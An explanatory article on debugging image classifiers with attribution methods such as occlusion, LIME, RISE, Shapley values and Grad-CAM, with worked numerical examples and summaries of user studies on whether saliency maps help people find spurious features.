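# Debugging image classifiers with explanation methods, and how to decide which method to trust

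## Faults in image classifiers and the methods used to find them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled photographs. No programmer writes the rule a network follows, so engineers cannot trace a mistake to a line of code. Explanation methods are techniques for recovering part of that rule from the trained network. Many of them produce an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap), an image-sized grid of scores for how much each pixel or region contributed to the network's answer. Engineers use these maps for debugging, which means finding out why a classifier makes a mistake or gets the right answer for a bad reason.

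The methods do not always give the same result. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* applies three of them to a photograph of a dog with a book, which VGG-16, a widely used network, had labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two highlight the dog and, oddly, some of the area around the book. The third highlights only the book. The network may not have used the dog in its classification, or one of the methods may be misleading. Examining the photograph more closely will not show which explanation is correct.

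### From pixels to class scores

A network that labels photographs as birds or dogs receives each photograph as a block of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer of a convolutional network holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights that covers perhaps 5 by 5 pixels. The network slides each filter across the photograph, and at every position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives large sums along some vertical edges and sums near zero on plain sky. The sums for all positions form a new grid, the filter's feature map. The network then usually sets negative values to zero (ReLU), and at some layers it shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest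 or the average value in each small square.

The second layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the first, so each of its values depends on a wider patch of the photograph. After many such layers the grids are coarse, often only 7 by 7, but there are hundreds of them. One may have high values wherever there is a beak, and another wherever there is a large area of blue. Nobody assigns these roles; they develop during training, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the labelled photographs.

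The last layers combine the feature maps into one number per class, the class score (or logit). Suppose the bird score is 4 and the dog score is 1. The usual way to get probabilities is to raise *e* to the power of each score and divide each result by their total, which gives "bird" about 95%. Many explanation methods use the class score rather than the probability, because the probability of "bird" can rise even when only the dog score has changed.

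Several of the methods also need the gradient of a class score. This is a list of 150,528 derivatives, one for each number in the photograph, and each derivative is the rate at which the bird score would change if that one number rose slightly. Close to a given photograph $x_0$ the gradient $w$ turns the network into a simple weighted sum:

$$S_{\text{bird}}(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_{\text{bird}}}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

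The gradient takes little computation because one backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. But it measures only the slope at one point. Suppose the bird score rises with the amount of blue until a tenth of the image is blue, then levels off. In a photograph that is half sky, a small change to any one sky pixel doesn't change the score, so the gradient there is zero, even though painting out the whole sky would lower the score. *Saliency Maps* describes the same effect, called saturation, in a single neuron.

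### How good test accuracy can hide a fault

Engineers test a classifier on photographs held back from training. They usually choose these at random from the same collection as the training photographs, so both sets contain the same coincidental patterns. If all the birds in the collection are in front of blue sky and all the dogs are on the ground, a network that has learned to associate blue with birds can score as well as one that has learned to recognize beaks and feathers. The sky is then a spurious feature, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

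Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task using at least three rules: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three work equally well on test images drawn in the same way, so such images can't reveal which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, since its filters treat all positions alike, whereas a fully connected network has a separate weight for every input. Convolutional networks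 learn other shortcuts, though, and one that learned to recognize cows from photographs of pastures can fail on a cow on a beach.

*Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 interactive article from Google PAIR, includes an example with photographs. It compares two models that sort cats from dogs and perform about equally well on a test set of 50 images. Every cat image in that set has a watermark in the corner. One of the models was trained on data in which every cat image also had a watermark, and it labels almost every image without one as a dog.

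The remedy in both cases was a second test set without the accident, but somebody has to know what the accident is to build one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets keep their systematic biases, so collecting more photographs from the same sources does not help much.

### Three places where a fault can enter

A spurious feature is only one kind of fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by whether they enter in the training data, in the model, or at test time, when the model is used.

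Faults in the training data include spurious features, such as the blue sky, and wrong labels, such as dogs that an annotator marked as birds. Faults in the model are in its weights. A bug in the code may reset some of a trained network's weights to random values just before use, or keep one layer frozen throughout training so that it never learns. At test time, a sound network trained on sound data may still receive an unsuitable input, such as a drawing or a photograph of a horse given to the bird-and-dog network.

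The photograph may also reach the network in the wrong form. Engineers normally rescale pixel values before training. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) subtract 0.485 from each red value and divide by 0.229, so the strongest possible red becomes roughly 2.25. If the program that serves users skips this step, the network receives 1.0 for the same pixel, and every photograph is washed out compared with the training photographs.

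The division matters for choosing a method because the faults have different symptoms. Reset weights lower accuracy so sharply that the fault is obvious without an explanation map, though a map might help to show which layer is broken. A spurious feature can leave test accuracy unchanged. It can also span the categories, because a classifier may learn from its training data to associate birds with sky but make errors only when it is given a photo of a bird on a lawn. Adebayo and colleagues concede that their scheme may not capture faults with several causes. They used it to introduce faults one at a time into several networks, including a bird-and-dog classifier, and to test which methods exposed them.

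### The families of methods

Four families of methods produce attribution maps.

- Perturbation methods mask the image. The engineer covers part of the photograph, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls. The covering needs a baseline image (black, grey, blurred or noise) that stands for "nothing there".
- Class activation maps add up the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, each weighted by its importance for the class, and stretch the coarse result over the photograph.
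- Relevance propagation starts from the class score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that produced it, until every pixel holds a share.
- Gradient methods use the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixels, either as it stands or averaged over altered copies of the photograph.

Concept methods represent a property that a person can name, such as "striped" or "blue background", as a direction in a layer's activations and measure how strongly the class score depends on it. Feature visualisation synthesises an image that activates a chosen neuron or class as strongly as possible, so it concerns the network in general rather than its answer to one photograph. Methods for finding influential training examples rank the training photographs by how much each contributed to a given prediction. Since a wrong label is attached to a training photograph, such a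 ranking seems better suited to finding it than a map of pixels.

### Cost and adaptation

Each explanation takes computation, measured in passes through the network or in seconds, and time for a person to read it. A plain gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Sliding a 16-by-16-pixel mask over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph takes 196 forward passes if the mask positions do not overlap, and 729 if the mask moves 8 pixels at a time.

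Nishankar and colleagues timed thirteen methods and found averages from 21 milliseconds to 11 seconds per explanation, a factor of about 500. The fastest was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the photograph. It should need more arithmetic than the plain gradient, which took 32 milliseconds, so differences of a few milliseconds probably depend more on the software than on the methods. The large differences are real. For a thousand photographs, the plain gradient would take half a minute and the slowest method, a sliding mask, about three hours. But a person who spends ten seconds on each map would also need nearly three hours, whichever method made it.

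Adaptation means the changes an engineer must make to the network, its training or the method's code before the method runs properly on a given architecture. Masking needs almost no adaptation because it only requires running the network. Class activation maps need a grid of features, which a convolutional network already produces. A vision transformer, the main alternative to a convolutional network, cuts the photograph into patches and processes them as a sequence, so the engineer first has to rearrange the sequence into a grid. On one standard transformer, Nishankar and colleagues also had to take the features from an earlier point in the network because no gradient reaches the final grid.

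Relevance propagation needs a rule for every type of layer. The version in Captum, a common software library, would not run on any of the networks tested, which at least made the problem visible. Another relevance tool could have used generic rules for layers it had no proper rules for, but the resulting map would have looked like any other. The researchers left those results blank instead.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

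If the bird-and-dog network classifies an image as "bird" because of the sky, an attribution map that highlights the bird is wrong. Most people would still find that map convincing, because they would have looked at the bird themselves.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. The paper is about language software, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers. For maps, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a faithful explanation identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. If a classifier relies on the sky and not the bird, a map can therefore fail by leaving out the sky or by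 including the bird.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure how faithful an explanation is to the model's reasoning. People who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only report whether the explanation looks right. They rule out human-made answer keys for the same reason. For example, a person's outline of the bird in a photo marks where the network ought to look, which may differ from where it does look.

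Results from brain scans support this. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training one type of convolutional network to tell three kinds of tumour apart, using 3,064 scan images in which radiologists had outlined the tumours. The first was ordinary training, and the second added an objective that rewards class activation maps for moving with the image when someone flips or crops it. With the added objective, the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%, and the share of the map's total score inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%.

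The study also scored faithfulness in three ways, each of which involves removing or restoring parts of the image in order of their ranking in the map and measuring how the prediction changes. One score improved, one got worse, and the third stayed at 0.57. These results don't prove that faithfulness was unchanged, because the study covers one dataset and one random seed, and such scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels. They do show that measuring overlap with the tumour is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

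Both versions classified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94% of the time, but the peak of the map fell on the tumour in under 13% of cases. Either the network relies on something outside the tumour or the map does not show what the network relies on. The first is possible, because earlier work had shown that other parts of these scans reveal the tumour type. Whenever a map highlights an unexpected region, an engineer who does not know whether the map is faithful cannot tell a fault in the classifier from a fault in the explanation method.

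A saliency map can mark the right pixels and still mislead, because it leaves the viewer to infer why they matter. One of Google PAIR's models tells cats from dogs by their colour, and its maps highlight the animal's face and body, which is arguably where the colour is.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because an explanation is simpler than the network it explains and so must differ from it on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so an explanation may be faithful enough for one model or type of image but not for another.

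### Checking a suspected fault and searching for an unknown one

An engineer who already suspects that a network identifies birds by the sky behind them can test this by cutting the birds out, pasting them onto grass, and checking whether the network still predicts "bird". Confirmation by intervention means adding or removing the suspected feature in this way and measuring whether the prediction changes. The test needs a control, such as pasting the same birds onto a different sky, because the pasting itself may change the prediction. An explanation map helps here mainly by suggesting what to cut out.

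Maps can also be used to check many images at once. Google PAIR took the highest 0.5% of gradient values in each map and counted how many fell within a rectangle around the watermark. This method requires knowing that there is a watermark and where it is.

Faults are harder to find when the engineer has no specific suspicion, because they must notice something odd in the maps without a known region to check. The fault may also involve something missing from the image. When Google PAIR trained a model with watermarks on only half of the cats, the model mistook many unmarked cats for dogs, and very few of the maps highlighted the empty corner where a watermark would have been. The article acknowledges that some of these errors may have come from poor training rather than the missing watermark. It also reports later experiments by Adebayo and others in which maps failed to help people detect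 certain spurious features they had not been told about. An engineer who finds nothing odd in a few hundred maps has therefore learned little about whether the classifier is sound.

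## Wolves in snow, methods that mask the image, and what people learn from them

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people notice a spurious feature. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Google's Inception network, already trained on other photographs, converted each picture into the outputs of one of its early layers. A logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) then learned to separate the two animals from those outputs. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or any light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

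The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations that marked the regions behind each prediction, and answered the same questions.

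Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

That is a large change, but the experiment had no comparison group. Every student answered the same questions twice about the same photographs, so a second look may have helped some even without explanations. The students also never saw explanations for a sound classifier, so we can't tell from the study how often people would suspect a fault where there was none. And the classifier's reliance on snow was fairly easy to spot, since nearly half of the students had guessed it from the predictions alone.

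### Four ways to mask an image

The explanations came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a perturbation method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Perturbation methods differ in which parts of the photograph they hide and how they turn the recorded scores into a map.

We divide a photograph into $d$ regions. A mask $z$ is a list of $d$ ones and zeros, with 1 for visible regions and 0 for hidden ones, and $f(z)$ is the class score when the baseline image replaces the hidden regions.

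Occlusion is the simplest method. It slides a square patch across the photograph and records how far the score drops at each position:

$$A_i = f(\text{everything visible}) - f(\text{everything visible except region } i)$$

A large positive value means the score depended on that region. Where patches overlap, each pixel gets the average drop across the patches that covered it.

LIME hides several regions at once, in four steps.

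1. A segmentation program divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels.
2. LIME draws many random masks, greys out the hidden superpixels and runs the classifier on each altered photograph.
3. It gives each altered photograph a weight $\pi(z)$, which is larger the closer the photograph is to the original.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum, $g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$, to the recorded scores.

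The fit makes this total error as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D(z)$ is the distance between the altered photograph and the original, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The fitted $w_i$ is the score of superpixel $i$ in the attribution map. LIME limits the number of superpixels with a non-zero $w_i$ to keep the explanation readable. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten when they explained Inception's predictions. They fitted the probability of a class, but the same procedure works for the class score.

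RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) needs no segmentation and fits no model. It draws $N$ coarse grids of visible and hidden cells at random, enlarges each grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, and multiplies the photograph by it. If $M_k(p)$ is the visibility of pixel $p$ under mask $k$, and $\bar{m}$ is the average visibility, the pixel's score is

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{N\,\bar{m}} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(M_k)\, M_k(p)$$

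This is roughly the average class score over the masks that left the pixel visible.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine uncovering the regions of a fully masked photograph one by one. The Shapley value of region $i$ is the average change in the class score at the moment when region $i$ appears, taken over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

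The sum runs over every set $S$ of visible regions that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of regions in the set. The values of all the regions add up to exactly the score of the whole photograph minus the score of the fully masked one.

An exact calculation needs every possible mask, so engineers approximate it. KernelSHAP, the usual approximation for classifiers of any type, runs the same kind of regression as LIME with different weights. For a mask with $|z|$ visible regions the weight is

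$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

This formula gives the most weight to masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing. The weight is infinite for the whole photograph and the fully masked one, so KernelSHAP requires the fitted sum to match the score exactly for both.

### A worked example with four superpixels

Suppose a photograph of a husky has four superpixels: snow on the left, snow on the right, the dog's face, and some trees. With all four greyed out, the wolf score is 0. Uncovering either patch of snow raises the score by 4, but uncovering both raises it no further. Uncovering the face lowers the score by 1, and uncovering the trees has no effect. The whole photograph therefore has a wolf score of 3.

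Occlusion gives the snow an attribution of 0. Hiding either patch of snow leaves the score at 3 because the other patch is still visible. Hiding the face raises the score to 4, so the face gets −1, and everything else gets 0. An engineer looking at this map would see nothing wrong with the background. An occluding patch large enough to cover all the snow would solve the problem, but the engineer has to choose its size before knowing about the snow.

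Shapley values split the credit between the left and right snow. In half of all orders the left snow appears before the right snow and adds 4, and in the other half it adds nothing, so it averages 2. The right snow also averages 2. The face gets −1 and the trees get 0, which makes a total of 3, as it should. KernelSHAP gives the same numbers if it uses all 16 masks.

For the same photograph and classifier, the LIME result depends on the kernel width. Suppose LIME uses each of the 16 masks once, and each additional hidden superpixel cuts a mask's weight to a third. The masks that hide the right snow then carry a quarter of the total weight. The left snow matters only in those masks, where it adds 4, so its fitted weight is 4 × ¼ = 1. If all masks had equal weight, it would be 2, the same as the Shapley value. With a very narrow kernel, it would approach 0, as in occlusion.

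RISE with the same 16 masks gives each patch of snow 3.5, the trees 2.5 and the face 2. The average score over all 16 masks is also 2.5, so the trees' score doesn't mean that they support "wolf". Only the differences between regions are informative, and here they rank the regions correctly.

| Method | Left snow | Right snow | Face | Trees | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
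| LIME (weights fall by two thirds) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 16 |
| RISE | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 16 |

Occlusion took five forward passes, one for the whole photograph and one for each hidden superpixel. The other methods took 16, because four superpixels allow $2^4$ masks. With 50 superpixels there would be more than a million billion masks, so LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP take a random sample, commonly of one thousand to several thousand. Each mask requires one pass, and in 2016 LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network. If the sample is too small, two runs on the same photograph can give noticeably different maps. Occlusion doesn't use random samples, and with a 16-pixel patch it needs only the few hundred passes worked out earlier.

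### What masking does without, and what it still needs

These methods don't require access to the network's weights, layers or gradients. The engineer submits a picture, reads the score and repeats, so the same code works for a convolutional network, a vision transformer, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), or a commercial classifier that the engineer can only use over the internet.

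The engineer still has to choose the regions, the baseline image, the number of masks and, for LIME, the kernel width. A poor choice can hide the fault. With a white baseline image, for example, masking a patch of snow would hardly change the husky classifier's score, because the masked patch would still resemble snow. Some faults aren't confined to particular regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent superpixels can explain, because the tone covers the whole image.

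### Predicting the classifier's answers

A correct map is useful for debugging only if someone can learn from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky-and-wolf test with comparison groups and added two harder tasks. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept about 240 for each task after removing careless participants. They measured how well people could predict the classifier's answers, right or wrong, on new photographs, and didn't ask about trust.

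Each participant studied five photographs and the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and went through this cycle three times. One group saw only the photographs and the answers. Six groups also saw attribution maps while studying, but not during the tests, and each group's maps came from a different method. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching regions and were unrelated to the classifier. In the husky task, the classifier was wrong about half of the examples, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky didn't help participants predict its answers.

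One of the two harder tasks used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The other used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A widely used network often confuses the two foxes, and again half of its answers were wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers that some of the groups predicted correctly in the last of the three tests.

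| Maps during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Eye-catching regions (control) | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM (a class activation map) | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

On the wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all gave a statistically significant improvement over no maps. The control maps did not help, so the benefit didn't come from having something extra to look at. On the leaves, the improvements were smaller. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the photograph) were significantly better than no maps, but Grad-CAM was not. No method helped on the foxes.

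Colin and colleagues think the foxes were hard because a map shows where the network's evidence is but not what it is. If the maps for both foxes highlight the ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their width, their colour or the shape of their tips. When a map highlights snow, the viewer can tell what the evidence is. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task, and found that maps were less useful the more alike the regions were. With only three tasks, this is suggestive at best, but their explanation fits the results better than their other hypotheses, that the fox maps were less faithful or more complicated.

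### Checking predictions and choosing between models

Engineers also need to decide which of a classifier's answers to reject. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing more. Others also saw one of three kinds of map: Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation (a masking method that searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest confidence), or a map of the most prominent object, made by a program that doesn't use the classifier. Instead of a map, the remaining group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class whose late-layer features in the network were closest to those of the photograph being judged.

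The test photographs were split equally among correct predictions, ordinary mistakes, and adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network. On ImageNet, people shown training photographs judged 76.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 73.9% for Extremal Perturbation maps, 72.6% for Grad-CAM maps, 72.1% for the prominent-object map, and 72.4% for the confidence score alone. The differences between the three kinds of map were not significant. Since the prominent-object map contains no information about the classifier, there is little sign that people learned anything about the network from the other two.

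Training photographs probably helped because they gave people something to compare. When the network called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", three photographs of real lorikeets made the difference in plumage obvious. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, which it often does whether the label is right or wrong. In a second test, on 120 breeds of dog, training photographs lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, and Extremal Perturbation lowered it to 56.7%. The harm from training photographs seems to come from the adversarial images, because on unaltered images of dogs the photographs gave the best result of any method. On adversarial images, the photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, which made the wrong label more convincing. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The six with training photographs averaged 76.7% and the five with Grad-CAM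 averaged 68.0%, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

Choosing between two models is closer to an engineer's daily work. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, trained one network to detect buses and trains, and another for the same task but with wrong labels, so that it detected cars, vans and trucks. People with machine learning experience studied 32 examples and then chose the better network for particular photographs and settings. Without explanation maps, they chose correctly 67.8% of the time. With SmoothGrad maps on the study examples only, they scored 80.0%, but with the maps during the test as well, they scored 48.9%. Grad-CAM made almost no difference either way. The researchers also designed an artificial "oracle" map whose pattern revealed the correct answer, and people who had it during both study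 and test scored only 75.6%.

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Judging by the published percentages and margins of error, each group probably had about six people, so the study could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points. In their written comments afterwards, 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned how one network reacted to cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those without maps, but the choices of people with oracle maps were not reliably better. Im and colleagues suggest that some of the others had noticed the same behaviour and not considered it important. In a second task, predicting the effect of blurring a photograph, people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps were less likely to describe a simple pattern that most people without maps had noticed.

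Maps can also lead people to choose the worse model. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, showed 40 people relevance propagation maps from face-recognition networks. They had trained a fair network on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and two biased ones on sets in which either the dark-skinned or the light-skinned faces appeared only from the front. When the biased network was trained without side views of dark-skinned faces, participants favoured the fair network in 52.8% of trials, close to chance. When it was trained without side views of light-skinned faces, they chose the biased network in 58.1% of trials, significantly more often than chance. The bias in both networks comes from images missing from the training set, so it does not correspond to a particular part of any one face.

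### Maps that score well and maps that help

Researchers often rate maps with formulas because user studies take time and money, although Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at only $50. Formulas and user studies can produce different rankings. Kares, Speith and colleagues used both to compare LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that passes only positive values backwards) in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025). Their 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with maps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

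Grad-CAM helped people most, by a small margin. With it, their estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. They made the wrong prediction for 37% of the individual photographs, compared with 39% and 40%, but the difference between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation here was not significant. Every group had maps, so the study doesn't show whether any of the three methods is better than having no map. Participants reported similar levels of trust and satisfaction with all three.

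A different method did best on the mathematical scores. Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within a single method, maps with better scores went with better estimates, and often found the reverse. One score measures how quickly the network's confidence returns as pixels are restored in the order the map ranks them, and LIME maps that did well on it went with larger errors. On a score based on deleting pixels, better values did go with smaller errors for LIME and Guided Backpropagation.

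Other comparisons give little more support to formulas for scoring explanations. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between people's accuracy and how much a map overlapped with the object. Colin and colleagues found that a faithfulness score based on deletion was at best weakly related to usefulness, and the relation may have been negative.

Faithfulness still matters, but viewers may learn nothing from a map even if it accurately shows that the classifier relied on a fox's ears. An engineer who wants to know whether a method helps people find a classifier's faults has to test it with people, preferably on the kind of fault that matters.

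### Tasks in which maps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies found by February 2024. Of these, 47 compared people's performance with and without maps. Maps improved performance in 55% of the 47, made no difference in 70%, and made it worse in 30%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. They don't measure the size of the effects. The studies also vary in quality, and only about half of all 68 reported any statistical analysis.

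Much of the variation in results comes from the task. Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, including doctors reading medical scans. They helped more when people had to work out what the classifier was doing, and the evidence was most consistent for finding bugs and biases. That evidence includes two studies by Adebayo and colleagues in which maps made people less willing to recommend a faulty model, although people still didn't reject it. Maps did not help when the network confused two classes that look alike, as with the foxes. Müller concludes that a map is useful when knowing which part of the image the network used is enough to understand the fault.

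The choice of method often mattered little. In several studies, even badly distorted maps did not reduce people's performance, which suggests that they weren't relying on the maps. The choice sometimes did matter when people were looking for faults. In one study, Grad-CAM helped people notice that a network relied on an artefact in the data, while people using Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. Maps were better at showing that a network used the artefact than at showing that it did not.

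Several studies in the review combined maps with information about what the network had detected in the highlighted region, such as similar training photographs or scores for named concepts. All of these combinations helped people more than maps alone. But many of the studies came from researchers promoting a new method, and Müller warns that such comparisons tend to favour the new method.

Even experienced people can misread a map. In one of the studies she covers, AI experts who found an apparent problem in a few maps tended to stop looking for others. An engineer who noticed the husky classifier's reliance on snow could stop there too, and miss that it also predicted "wolf" for light backgrounds without snow.

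## Hospital markers in chest X-rays and class activation maps

Grad-CAM, which helped people most on the husky task, takes far less computation than masking. Class activation maps use the network's internal feature maps, so they need only one or two passes. Medical researchers often use them to check whether a classifier responds to the disease or to something else in the scan.

### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

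Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with one particular kind of ending. In these networks, global average pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average value. The class score is then a weighted sum of the averages. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of positions in the grid, and $w^c_k$ the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$. Leaving out a constant term, the class score is

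$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Its average is the class score, so it divides the score exactly among the positions.

A drawback of class activation maps is that they require a network to end with global average pooling and a single linear layer. VGG-16, for example, instead passes its last feature maps through fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every position. Zhou and colleagues replaced such layers with one more convolutional layer and global average pooling, then trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million photographs. VGG's error rate on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The error rate of AlexNet, an older network, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two more convolutional layers reversed most of that increase.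 Altering the network is also a problem for debugging, because the maps then describe the altered network rather than the one with the fault.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) removes the need for retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate the weight of each feature map from the gradient of the class score:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

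Each feature map's weight is the average of the derivatives with respect to the values in that map, not the pixels. The ReLU removes negative values, which probably mark evidence for other classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the ReLU, the error in locating the labelled object rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. It works on any convolutional network whose gradients the engineer can calculate, and on a vision transformer after the rearrangement described earlier.

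The two methods agree when the pooling layer is present. In that case, raising any single value of feature map $k$ by one raises its average by $1/Z$ and the class score by $w^c_k/Z$. Every derivative is therefore $w^c_k/Z$, and so is their average:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero. Dividing by $Z$ makes no visible difference because software rescales the map before displaying it. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, which removes $Z$.

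### Grad-CAM on two small feature maps

Suppose a network looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its last convolutional layer has only two feature maps of 2 by 2 values. The first has high values where there is a metal marker, and the second where there is clear lung:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The backward pass gives the derivatives of the pneumonia score:

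$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their averages are 2 and −1, so the Grad-CAM map is

$$\text{ReLU}\!\left(2A^1 - A^2\right) = \text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map highlights the top left, where the marker is. If the network had ended in global average pooling with weights of 8 and −4, every derivative would have been 2 in the first feature map and −1 in the second. CAM would have given 32, −8, 4 and −12, four times the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU.

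Averaging the derivatives can also hide a feature. Suppose a marker raises the pneumonia score at the top left and lowers it at the bottom left, so the derivatives for the first feature map are 4 and −4 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. They average to 0, so the feature map gets a weight of 0 and the marker disappears from the class activation map, even though the score depends on it. This can't happen with global average pooling, because it treats all positions alike.

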